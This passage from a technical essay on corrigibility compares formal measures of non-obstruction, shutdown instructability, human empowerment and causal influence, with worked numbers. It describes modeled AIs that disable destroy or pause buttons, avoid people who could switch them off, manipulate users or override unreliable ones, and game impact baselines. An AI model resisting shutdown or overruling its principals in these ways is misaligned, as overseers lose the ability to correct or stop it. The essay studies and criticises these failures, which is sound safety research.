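That question is the baseline problem, which is serious for non-obstruction. Suppose another laboratory is about to release an AI that will kill everyone. If the AI being evaluated stays off, attainable utility is close to zero for almost every goal, so that AI could kill everyone itself and still count as non-obstructive. In a safe world, a friendly AI would fail the test if switching it on happened to set off a distant nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents, even though it did nothing that anybody would call obstructive.

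Turner accepts these results as consequences of scoring what happens, regardless of what the AI intends. For the doomed world, he suggests reading "off" as what the designers could achieve by their own efforts over, say, a month. This seems reasonable for thinking about a design, but it replaces the real alternative with an imaginary one that someone has to choose. A short period also leaves out harms that take longer to appear, so an AI that is useful for a month and then takes over would pass.

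A similar problem arises if people would reboot the AI, or switch on a near-copy, when it failed to start. The "off" world then contains almost the same AI, so we learn very little from comparing it with the "on" world. Turner's sensible reading excludes this case too.

Even a realistic baseline may be a poor standard, because people left to themselves make mistakes that favor some goals over others. Suppose they can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan is ideal for Q but achieves only 40% of what is possible for P. An AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Telling them about it would lower their attainable utility for Q, so strict non-obstruction forbids telling them. Turner and the critic who raised this agreed that a small margin, such as allowing a 2% loss on any goal, would handle the likely cases. But the margin has to be larger than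 the loss, and nobody has given a rule for setting it.

Attainable utility preservation has its own version of the problem, since it treats doing nothing as safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. It is also unclear when the inaction should start. If the agent compares the world with one in which it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

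Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But then the agent may also lose its reason to clean up after itself. For example, the agent might open the front door to go shopping, knowing that the wind will knock over a vase unless it closes the door again. It is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues concluded that a good baseline should permit this second kind of undoing and prevent the first, and that no existing baseline did both.

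### Comparing with shutdown

Carey and Everitt use a different alternative, in which the AI has already begun to act and then shuts down. Their model contains the human's request H, the shutdown event S, and the human's utility U, with 0 as a neutral level. H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the AI and any subagents have done so. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

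1. Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If somebody intervened to set the request to "shut down", the AI would certainly shut down. This covers requests that would never arise in practice.
2. Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect carrying on to be worse than shutting down. They may also request it needlessly. The AI's policy has to ensure that the human is vigilant with probability 1.
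3. Caution: E[U with S set to 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down would not, on average, leave the human below the neutral level.

Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy is beneficial, which means the human's expected utility is at least 0. Suppose shutdown has utility 0, and carrying on has utility 4 for half of all users and −6 for the rest. If everyone in the second half asks the AI to stop and it obeys, the average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. If the AI talks them out of asking, the average is −1. The general proof works the same way. Vigilance and obedience ensure a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, and in all other cases carrying on is at least as good. The result is therefore never worse than always shutting down, which caution guarantees has an expected utility of at least 0.

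Caution is meant to stop the AI from making itself indispensable. Suppose it has arranged things so that shutdown would be worth −10 to every user. No user then has a reason to ask for shutdown, even those for whom continuing is worth −6. The average is −1 even though the human is vigilant and the AI is obedient.

An AI could also shut down at the right times without waiting for instructions. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if it always shuts down when the human should expect carrying on to be worse than stopping, whether or not the human asks. A policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is also beneficial. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse holds only under extra conditions. The AI must be cautious, it must sometimes keep running, its decision must determine whether it shuts down, and it must be suitably uncertain about what the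 human wants. Even then, the theorem guarantees only a weaker form of instructability, in which the AI obeys the requests that actually occur.

Their version of non-obstruction requires a policy to do at least as well as shutdown even after the human's utility function changes, along with any resulting change in the human's behavior. They consider every change that leaves a vigilant human vigilant. A policy meets the requirement for all of these changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. To prove that obedience is necessary, they construct a human who loses a large amount of utility when disobeyed. If the AI ignores 1% of shutdown requests and each refusal lowers the human's utility by 1,000, the expected loss is 10 per request, and a larger loss per refusal can outweigh any benefit.

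This is consistent with Turner's example of a harmless AI in hiding, which obeys nobody and seems to obstruct nobody. Carey and Everitt's range of goals includes people who care intensely about obedience for its own sake, and the hidden AI does obstruct them. The theorem therefore supports Turner's view that non-obstruction explains the value of corrigibility, but only for a very demanding set of goals. If no refusal could reduce a person's utility by more than 100, an AI that ignored 1% of requests would reduce it by at most 1 per request on average, and its other work might easily make up for that. The same demanding set of goals also separates the two routes to a timely shutdown. The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what they request is shutdown aligned, but it obstructs a user who simply wants to be obeyed.

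The change of baseline also matters when an AI does harm before the human can respond. That harm remains even if the AI then shuts down, so it cancels out of the comparison. An AI that destroys the human's house in its first second and obeys every later instruction can therefore be non-obstructive in Carey and Everitt's sense, though not in Turner's. It still fails the caution condition if the damage leaves the human below the neutral level.

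None of the three existing algorithms that Carey and Everitt examine meets their definition in general. Utility indifference yields the weaker form of instructability if several assumptions hold, including that an indifferent AI will keep the human vigilant and will still be able to obey after its first action. Causal indifference can yield the full form, but it also assumes that an indifferent AI will keep the human vigilant.

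In the third, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the AI tries to maximize the human's utility while learning that utility from the human's behavior. The AI is shutdown aligned if it can work out the human's values exactly and certain other conditions hold. Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulation distorts the human's request in one of two ways. The AI manipulates the human and then corrects for the distortion it thinks more likely. If it guesses wrong, the human does worse than if the AI had shut down. An AI that obeyed the human without manipulating them would have done well in either case.

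Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximizes an ordinary task reward subject to constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy satisfies all three, the algorithm finds one that does. However, vigilance and caution are defined by the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could tell the AI to maximize it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and look for approximations that need less knowledge of human values. For vigilance, they suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, or detecting lies with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. For caution, they suggest attainable utility preservation.

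## Counting the outcomes a principal can bring about

A cruder approach than Carey and Everitt's doesn't require knowing the human's true utility function. It counts the different outcomes the human could bring about and has the AI keep that number high, assuming that someone who can bring about many outcomes can probably bring about the one they want.

The usual way of counting comes from research on simulated organisms. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single quantity that would explain why sugar is good for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Their answer was that each of these provides more options. To measure options, they treated the link between an agent's actions and what it later senses as a communication channel. Channel-capacity empowerment is the most information that the agent's actions could carry through this channel in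 *n* steps:

E(*s*) = max over *p* of I(A; S_n)

Here A is a sequence of *n* actions starting from state *s*, S_n is what the agent senses afterwards, and *p* assigns a probability to each possible sequence. If the agent can reliably bring about any one of *k* outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ *k* bits. A person who can walk to any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, however many routes lead to each room. If a person has two buttons meant to produce different outcomes, but each produces the other's outcome a tenth of the time, their empowerment is 0.53 bits.

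This is the same calculation as Turner's policy-modification corrigibility, with the state of the world in place of the AI's policy. It measures what the agent could do, whether or not it will do it. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment might go to the edge of a cliff, though it wouldn't jump, because being there gives it the option of jumping.

### Robots that empower people

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots should preserve and increase the empowerment of the people around them. The three laws, from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, tell robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves. A robot would have to work out what words like "harm" mean, so Salge and Polani replaced each law with a channel:

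- Human empowerment runs from the person's actions to the person's own senses. It stands in for protecting people.
- Transfer empowerment runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It stands in for obedience, because it is high when the robot responds reliably to what the person does.
- Robot empowerment runs from the robot's actions to its own sensors, and stands in for self-preservation.

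In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so the person can pass, and low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. Blocking the beam doesn't increase human empowerment until the person is close enough to cross it.

The measure captures obedience less well because, as with Turner's measure, a robot that reliably did the opposite of every gesture would score as well as an obedient one. Salge and Polani expect people to learn a robot's responses and use them as a simple command language, which would help if the responses were useful.

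The self-preservation term causes a more serious problem for corrigibility. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a certain distance. Transfer empowerment is high around that distance, because the person can stop the robot by stepping forward. The robot's own empowerment starts to fall there, because any control the person gains over the robot's position is control the robot loses. A robot that valued only its own empowerment would therefore keep away from anyone who could switch it off. Salge and Polani don't settle how to weigh the three quantities against each other.

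They also warn that the result depends on how many steps ahead the robot looks. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead might stop a bullet, but it would count any short-term restriction as a loss, even one that prevented greater losses later, as environmental laws are supposed to do.

### From outcomes to goals

Channel capacity measures how much influence an agent has, regardless of whether that influence is useful. Klyubin and colleagues noted this with the example of a creature that lives in total darkness and has no need for eyes. If it can produce a flash that its eyes detect, its empowerment is higher with eyes than without them, even if the flash is useless. By the same measure, twenty independent light switches give a person 20 bits of empowerment, while the choice of whether to have an operation adds only 1.

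The measure also assumes that people can make perfect use of every action open to them, so the prisoner with the password-protected computer scores well again.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead count the goals a person could attain, given how that person is likely to behave. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the walls are blue. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, their more axiomatic version from August 2026, first defines the person's capability to attain a goal *g* from a state *s*:

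- C_g(*s*) = 1 if *s* already satisfies the goal.
- C_g(*s*) = 0 if events end in *s* without satisfying it.
- C_g(*s*) = γ × E[C_g(next state)] in all other cases.

The expectation assumes that the person pursues *g* in their usual imperfect way while the AI follows its policy and other people pursue goals of their own. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts delay, so capability is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for each step it takes. If γ is 0.9, the person's capability is 0.81 for a goal they are certain to attain in two steps, and 0.405 for a goal they have an even chance of attaining in two steps.

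The person's individual power adds up these capabilities over all the goals they might have:

I_h(*s*) = log₂ Σ C_g(*s*)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favor 2. The subscript *h* stands for the human and distinguishes this quantity from mutual information.

If we ignore delay, a person who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power, the same as with channel capacity. For example, a choice between two sure outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. The two measures can differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the person can toss one of two coins, where the first leads to outcome A or B and the second to C or D. The person can attain each of the four outcomes with probability 1/2, so with ζ at 2 the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. With ζ at 1, the sum would be 4 × 1/2 = 2, or 1 bit. Channel capacity is also 1 bit, because the outcome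 reveals which coin the person chose.

The table gives more examples, assuming a perfectly rational person for whom each outcome is a possible goal:

| Situation | Channel capacity | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of four sure outcomes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choice of two sure outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of two coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two buttons that go wrong a tenth of the time | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
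| One certain outcome, whatever the person does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four equally likely outcomes, whatever the person does | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The last two rows are odd because the person has no say in either case, yet the formula gives a fixed outcome a score 2 bits higher than a random one. Heitzig and Potham describe the random case as one where nature has all the power, and they like ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical, from −log₂ *k* to log₂ *k*. But with ζ = 2, an AI can also raise a person's score from −2 to 0 by picking one of the four outcomes and imposing it.

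The formula handles human error much better than channel capacity does. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to choose the option they want as any other single option. With four options, they choose correctly 77% of the time and have 1.24 bits of power. With nine, they choose correctly 56% of the time and have 1.47 bits, the maximum. With a hundred, they choose correctly 9% of the time and have −0.25 bits, although their channel capacity is 6.64. An AI that maximizes channel capacity would keep adding options, while one that maximizes individual power would stop at nine. The prisoner's score also falls, as it did with attainable utility.

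The light switches are still a problem. If every arrangement of twenty lights counts as a possible goal, this measure also gives 20 bits to a person who can reliably set them. It improves on channel capacity here only if someone chooses a sensible set of goals.

### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from seven axioms. The first four say roughly that:

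- power depends on how many goals have each level of capability, and not on which goals they are;
- power rises continuously with each capability;
- a goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which of them gives more power;
- adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

Together, these axioms imply that the measure is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal. The remaining axioms determine the form of the terms and which increasing function is applied to the sum.

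The fifth is a preference for reliability. Power must rise when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so each term has to grow faster than the capability. The sixth requires that multiplying all capabilities by the same factor never change which of two states gives more power. Besides positive exponents, as in C^ζ, only logarithms and negative exponents meet this condition, and neither is defined for a goal with a capability of zero. The seventh requires that when two unrelated situations are combined, and each goal joins one aim from each, the total power be the sum of the separate powers. The capability for a combined goal is the product of the two capabilities, so the sums multiply, and the logarithm turns that product into an addition. For example, somebody with 1 bit in one situation and 2 bits in the other has 3 bits altogether.

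Most of this is reasonable bookkeeping, but the fifth axiom is a substantive value judgment. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of success if they pursue an ordinary treatment and a 10% chance if they pursue an experimental one that would let them keep working. With ζ at 2, the sum is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, which gives a score of −0.29 bits. If the AI makes the ordinary treatment certain to succeed and the experimental one impossible, the score rises to 0. The axiom requires the measure to favor this change, even though a patient who wanted the experimental treatment loses their only chance at it. The change would therefore violate Turner's non-obstruction.

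The axioms for capability imply that C_g can be calculated by applying an increasing function to each of its possible next values, averaging the results, and applying another increasing function to that average, but they don't identify either function. Heitzig and Potham considered adding stricter axioms but decided it was more honest to make a "pragmatic choice" of the simplest form, the plain average multiplied by γ.

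The result that the two coin tosses are worth nothing depends on that pragmatic choice as well as on the axioms. The axioms would also allow averaging the squares of the next values, taking the square root and multiplying by γ. If we again ignore delay, an even chance of attaining a goal would then count as a capability of 0.71 instead of 0.5. The choice between two coin tosses would be worth 4 × 0.71² = 2, or 1 bit, even with ζ at 2.

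### Helping without guessing the goal

To calculate individual power, the AI needs a model of what a person would do if they had a given goal. For example, it predicts that somebody who wanted tea would walk to the kitchen and somebody who wanted to sleep would go upstairs. It doesn't estimate how likely the person is to want tea. If the person starts walking toward the kitchen, an AI using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would conclude that they probably want something there and might put the kettle on. Heitzig and Potham's AI would instead keep both the kitchen and the stairs clear. They designed it this way because people's goals change and are hard to infer from behavior.

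An AI that never forms a belief about what people want can't become confidently wrong about it, but its estimate of their power still depends on how accurately it models their behavior. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to wishful thinking. For example, an AI that overestimates how well people understand its instructions will think it has empowered them even when the instructions confused them.

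Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had already compared the two approaches on a small grid. A simulated person tries to walk to a goal, but heavy blocks are in the way, and an assistant that can't see the goal moves the blocks. One version of the assistant infers the goal from the person's steps. The other increases the person's empowerment, which it estimates by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct results. The person reached the goal in these percentages of 100 trials:

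| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal, with every space a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither moved again. The empowering assistant avoided this but helped less directly. With its help, the person took 4.8 steps on average from the center, compared with 2.6 when the assistant inferred the goal from a short list that included the real one.

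The same team then tested people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot, which couldn't see the flags, could override the player's controls. Calculating empowerment during play was too slow, so Du and colleagues gave one copilot a bonus for the spread of positions the craft reached in ten random simulations. Each of 20 participants played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with an ordinary one. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it, a statistically significant difference. They also rated their own control higher with the bonus, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

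The bonus helped mainly by making the craft more stable. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing. This is a reason to be cautious about using such a measure as a goal, although the copilot was maximizing a rough substitute for empowerment.

Later work has improved the approximations. Heitzig and Potham cite a 2024 method by Vivek Myers and colleagues, which estimates channel capacity from learned representations of states. Their own 2025 experiment used individual power, with ζ set to 2. It took place in a small grid where a locked door separates a simulated person from their goal. The robot first learned how the person would behave if their goal were to reach any given open square, and then learned to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of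 the way.

This is a nice result because nobody rewarded the robot for opening doors, but it comes from one small map with one person. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a second person and shows that an assistant can disempower a bystander while helping its user.

### Whether obedience follows

These experiments test whether an empowering AI is helpful. Heitzig and Potham offer worked examples for their stronger claim, that obedience and corrigibility would emerge by themselves.

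The first example shows why an AI that doesn't guess at people's goals might take orders. Suppose a person wants either A or B, and the AI can do either. If it does A regardless, the person's capability is 1 for A and 0 for B, which gives them 0 bits of power. If it offers two buttons without revealing what they do, the person has to guess, so each capability is one half and, with ζ at 2, they have −1 bit. If the AI labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels, a person who always presses the right one has 1 bit. The AI therefore makes a binding promise to do as the person asks. On this account, an order is a control that the AI has set up for the person to use, and it needn't be evidence of what they want.

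Heitzig and Potham add that the AI must consider the person sufficiently rational. If the person presses the right button with probability *q*, the sum is 2*q*². This exceeds 1, the sum when the AI decides by itself, only if *q* is above about 71%. An AI that expects the person to get 30% of orders wrong would score higher by ignoring them and choosing A. With ζ at 1, the sum would be 2*q*, and taking orders would score higher whenever the person was right more than half the time. The preference for reliability therefore gives the AI a reason to overrule people it considers unreliable.

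The 2025 paper also assumes part of its result. Its AI assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, which makes promises more valuable. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism. The 2026 version drops it and proves that, with a single perfectly rational person, the AI does at least as well by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway. This supports transparency, but the plan the AI commits to may not involve obeying the person.

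In another example, the person chooses A or B and gets each choice or confirmation wrong 10% of the time. The AI decides in advance how many times they must give the same answer before it acts, and if they contradict themselves, they start again. With γ at 0.99, acting on the first order gives each goal a capability of 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.96, but a second lowers it slightly because the added delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. The 2025 paper recommends two confirmations because its formula leaves out part of the effect of delay. An AI that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask, since that measure ignores human error. Asking for confirmation is sensible, but the rules of the example already bind the AI to obey after the last confirmation, so the example can't show that the AI would choose to obey.

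The example closest to the original shutdown problem gives the AI a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. It uses Heitzig and Potham's full objective, which also adds up power over time. A working button gives the person extra options, which raises their power, but if they press it they lose the AI's help, permanently in the case of the destroy button.

For most parameter values, the AI disables the destroy button. In the 2025 version, the person has the equivalent of 100 attainable goals with the AI's help. If they have a 1% chance of pressing each button at every step, the AI disables the destroy button however little the person depends on the AI. If the chance of pressing "destroy" falls to 0.1%, the AI leaves that button working only if the person could still attain at least about 92 of the 100 goals without the AI. The AI usually leaves the pause button working.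 But in a numerical example from the 2026 paper, where the AI's help raises the person's power from 90 to 100, the AI disables the pause button too if it expects the person to press it on more than about one step in eleven.

This is close to the opposite of corrigibility, because the more likely people are to want the AI stopped, the more reason it has to prevent them. The model treats button presses as random events with fixed probabilities and assumes that the AI is helpful. It leaves out that people might press the button because they have noticed something wrong with the AI. An AI with a mistaken model of human power would make the same calculation and also disable the button.

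Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They argue that it refuses only when refusing increases human power as they measure it, so the refusal may not be undesirable. This argument assumes that the measure and the AI's model of the world are both right, but people need a shutdown button mainly for cases where one of them is wrong. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also suggests having the AI assume some chance that it will become corrupted and start reducing human power. This should make a working destroy button more valuable, but the paper doesn't recalculate the example with that assumption.

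## Harms's measure of a principal's causal influence

Heitzig and Potham's AI may disable its destroy button because a person who pressed it would have fewer attainable goals afterwards. Max Harms's formula instead measures how much a person's values shape the world through their choices. In a single round, if the principal wants the AI destroyed, asks for this and gets it, the formula counts the result as an exercise of power.

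Harms works at MIRI but developed the formula independently. He published it in June 2024 in the series of essays that *0. CAST* introduces. In a note he later added there, he admits that the formula "failed catastrophically", because a very capable AI could get a high score by doing terrible things. The formula is still worth building up step by step, because it handles several cases that the other measures could not, and its flaw is hard to see without knowing how the parts fit together.

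### Values, actions and outcomes

Harms begins with a causal diagram of four nodes. For a principal called Alice, they are:

- Values (V): what Alice wants, written as a function that gives each possible outcome a number between −100 and 100.
- Actions (A): what she deliberately does, such as placing an order.
- Domain (D): the part of the world in question, such as her diet or whether Bob likes her.
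- Environment (X): everything that influences her values, including her genes, any brainwashing and the AI's policy.

The environment affects the other three nodes. Alice's values affect her actions, and her actions affect the domain. Another arrow runs directly from her values to the domain. It represents side channels, such as body language, through which somebody could learn what Alice wants and act on it without being asked.

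Alice has power over the domain to the extent that her values affect it through her actions. Measuring this requires varying her values, so Harms assumes that the environment can make some values much more likely than others but can never rule any out. He also assumes that Alice has at least a tiny chance of taking any possible action, whatever her values.

The calculation varies the principal's values while holding the environment fixed. To see why, suppose an AI tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the AI makes Alice love pizza and serves her pizza. If it lands tails, the AI makes her love cake and serves her cake. Her dinners always match her values, so if we averaged over the coin, she would seem to be in control. If we fix the coin at heads, she gets pizza whatever she wants, which correctly shows that she has no power.

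### Local power

Harms first tried comparing Alice's action with doing nothing. He gave this up after considering a hypothetical AI that watches her body language and rearranges the world to suit her as soon as she does anything. Acting is then much better for Alice than not acting, but which action she takes makes no difference.

Comparing the real Alice with an Alice who has different values would not solve the problem by itself. The AI would read those different values too, so the outcome would change with them even if the AI ignored her actions.

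Harms's solution is to vary the values behind the action without varying the values that the rest of the world responds to. Let *v* be Alice's values, and let *w* be another set of values, chosen at random from a fixed distribution Q. (Q favors simple values and ignores which ones Alice is likely to have.) Her local power in environment *x* is then

L(*x*, *v*) = E[*v*(D) | she acts on *v*, the world responds to *w*] − E[*v*(D) | she acts on *w*, the world responds to *w*]

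The averages run over *w*, the action and the outcome. Both terms use *v* to score the outcome. Alice acts on *v* in the first term and on *w* in the second, but in both, anyone who reads her values directly will find *w*. Her action is therefore the only sign of *v* in the first term. If the outcome scores higher there than in the second term, the improvement must have come through her action.

### Queen Alice's dinner

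In Harms's example, Alice is a queen and the domain is her dinner. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants ignore her body language, and bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. Under Q, her value for each dish is independent and equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100.

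Alice gets pizza if she orders it and the servants get it right, or if she orders something else and they bring pizza by mistake. The probability is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645. Cake and broccoli each have a probability of 0.1775. The first term is therefore

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5

For the second term, Alice orders according to random values. Each dish is equally likely to be the favorite, so each is equally likely to arrive, and the average value, judged by her own values, is (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31, which is about 16% of the distance between the worst and best possible values.

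If the servants always bring what she orders, the first term rises to 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 70. The second term stays the same, so her local power is about 57.

Now suppose the servants become so good at reading Alice that they ignore her orders and always bring her favorite dish. She eats pizza every night, which is better than she did with the obedient servants, since she sometimes ordered the wrong thing. But these servants respond to *w* in both terms of the formula, and her order changes nothing, so both terms equal 13.3 and her local power is 0.

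The measure is designed to produce this result, which explains the formula's unusual structure. If the servants responded to *v* in the first term and *w* in the second, the mind readers would score 80 − 13.3 = 66.7, more than the servants who do exactly as she says.

The same method gives scores for some other kitchens:

| What the servants do | Average value of Alice's real dinners | Local power |
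|---|---|---|
| Follow orders, 70% accurately | 44.5 | 31.2 |
| Follow orders perfectly | 70 | 56.7 |
| Follow orders half the time, read her mind the other half | 75 | 28.3 |
| Read her mind and ignore her orders | 80 | 0 |
| Always bring pizza | 80 | 0 |
| Bring broccoli for pizza, pizza for cake, cake for broccoli | −40.5 | −53.8 |

A measure based on mutual information would give the servants in the last row the maximum score, because each order still leads to a different dish. Harms's formula gives them a negative score as long as Alice names the dish she wants. If she learned the code, she would say "cake" when she wanted pizza, and her local power would return to 56.7. Because the formula uses what she would actually do, a computer whose password she doesn't know also adds little to her score.

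The measure can also reflect deception without defining it. Suppose the servants are perfectly obedient, but somebody has convinced Alice that the pizza is poisoned. Whatever her values, she now orders the better of the other two dishes 90% of the time. The first term is now 10.5, and the second is −15 because she would avoid the pizza with other values too. Her local power is 25.5, less than half of what it was before the lie.

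The formula scores the kitchen of mind readers, which always pleases Alice, below one that gets three orders in ten wrong. This ranking would be absurd if the formula measured how well off she is, but corrigibility is meant for cases where the AI has misjudged something. If the mind readers ever misjudged Alice, she could order pizza all evening and still get broccoli. Harms raised the same problem with a reader who thought that an AI may do what he wants instead of what he says, as long as it is right about what he wants. Harms replied that such an AI, if confident that it knew better than its principal, would not stop when told to shut down.

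The score of 0, the formula's most distinctive result, depends on a clear line between deliberate actions and side channels. If a glance at the pizza counts as an order, the mind readers become perfectly obedient servants and score 66.7. Harms lists as an open question what would happen if an AI decided that no natural line exists. This seems to me a serious gap, since people also give instructions by nodding, pointing and raising an eyebrow, and these gestures have to be classified too.

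### From power to a corrigibility score

Local power describes a person with one particular set of values. If Alice hardly cared about food and rated the three dishes 1, 0 and −1, her local power would be only 0.85 even with perfect servants. But she would still be able to get whatever she ordered, and Harms wants to count power over things that a person happens not to care about. He therefore defines power as the average of local power over all the values in Q:

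power(*x*) = E[L(*x*, *v*)], with *v* chosen from Q

In the dinner example, under a randomly chosen set of values, the favorite dish scores about 50 on average, the second choice 0 and the least favorite about −50. Alice's power is about 42.7 with perfect servants and 23.5 with the original ones.

The empowerment gain of a policy π compares the principal's expected power under that policy with their expected power under the null policy π₀, in which the AI does nothing:

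gain(π) = E[power | π] − E[power | π₀]

Suppose the servants would stay at 70% accuracy if the AI did nothing, but the AI trains them until they make no mistakes. The gain is 42.7 − 23.5 = 19.2.

An AI that maximized only this gain would have no reason to leave Alice's values alone. The values that she actually has don't enter into her power, because the formula averages over Q. The AI therefore gains nothing by making her values easier to satisfy, but if it could increase her power by completely rewriting her values, it would do so. Harms considered this really bad, so he added a second factor:

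corrigibility(π) = gain(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

P(V | π) is the probability of each set of values the principal might actually come to have under the AI's policy, π. The similarity, sim, is 1 if this distribution is the same as under the null policy and approaches 0 as the two overlap less. Harms suggests e^(−K) as one possible way to calculate sim, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

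For example, suppose Alice would be equally likely to end up preferring pizza or cake if the AI did nothing. But the AI talks so much about pizza while training the servants that the chances become 80% for pizza and 20% for cake. K is then 0.19 and the similarity is 0.82, so the score falls from 19.2 to about 16. The similarity factor is crude because it would penalize the AI just as much if Alice had welcomed the change.

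Harms began with a points system that included 100 points for following the principal's commands and a 200-point penalty for manipulation. But almost any action has some tiny chance of changing a person's values, so an AI could incur the full penalty just for saying good morning. Multiplying by a similarity instead makes the penalty proportional to the change. It also meant Harms did not have to decide how many units of power to subtract for a given change in values, which he saw no obvious way to do.

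### One round of the shutdown problem

In Harms's version of the three-step shutdown problem, a policy specifies what the AI does before the principal's request and how it responds afterwards in every possible case. The response can depend on the principal's values as well as their request, so the AI may know exactly what the principal wants.

For example, suppose the AI can only shut down or carry on. Q contains two equally weighted sets of values, one in which shutdown is worth 100 and carrying on is worth −100, and one in which these are reversed. The real principal is 99% likely to want a shutdown, and the AI knows this. If the principal is free to choose, they always ask for what they want.

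| The AI's policy | How often the principal gets what they want | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 99% | 0 |
| Disable the button and carry on | 1% | 0 |
| Force the principal to request a shutdown, then obey | 99% | 0 |
| Read the principal's values and ignore the request | 100% | 0 |
| Wait, then do as the principal asks | 100% | 100 |

If the AI shuts down at once, the outcome is the same whatever the principal asks for next, so the principal has no power over it. The 99% makes no difference, because power depends on Q and not on the AI's estimate of what this principal wants. The AI therefore waits, even though it is almost certain which request is coming. When the principal asks for a shutdown, the AI shuts down, because the principal has power only if the AI's policy is to follow either request. If doing nothing would leave the principal with no power and the AI hasn't changed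 the principal's values, its corrigibility score is the full 100.

The third row shows why the AI has no incentive to force a particular request. A forced request doesn't depend on the principal's values, so it gives the principal no power, and the AI gains nothing by obeying it.

The formula also gives the AI a reason to prepare for the principal's requests. If the button is broken, repairing it raises the principal's power from 0 to 100. If one request in five produces the wrong result, the principal's power is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, and reducing the errors to one in twenty raises it to 90. An agent that is merely indifferent to the button has no reason to make either improvement.

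Harms works out what this leads to if the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome in the domain and the principal's action fully reveals their values. If the AI does the best it can by those values, the principal's power is approximately

E[*v*(best outcome by *v*) − *v*(best outcome by *w*)]

This expression no longer depends on the environment, so nothing the AI does to its surroundings can raise the score further. In the dinner example, the limit is about 50, compared with 42.7 when the servants are perfect but Alice sometimes orders the wrong dish. Harms was already a little worried about the subtracted term in 2024, because an AI could also raise the score by shrinking that term. The result in the table avoids this problem because there are only two outcomes. The result fails when the AI can also bring about an outcome that is bad by almost any set of values.

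Even without that flaw, the example covers less than the original problem. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that does useful work until somebody stops it, whereas Harms's agent only makes preparations until it receives its first request. Harms acknowledged this and said that a full solution would need at least two commands, one to make paperclips and a later one to shut down. The single round also gives the agent less reason to resist shutdown, because nothing happens after its last action and so shutting down doesn't deprive the principal of any future help. With more time steps it would, and the agent may then have a reason to refuse, as Heitzig and Potham's AI did.

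### What the formula leaves out

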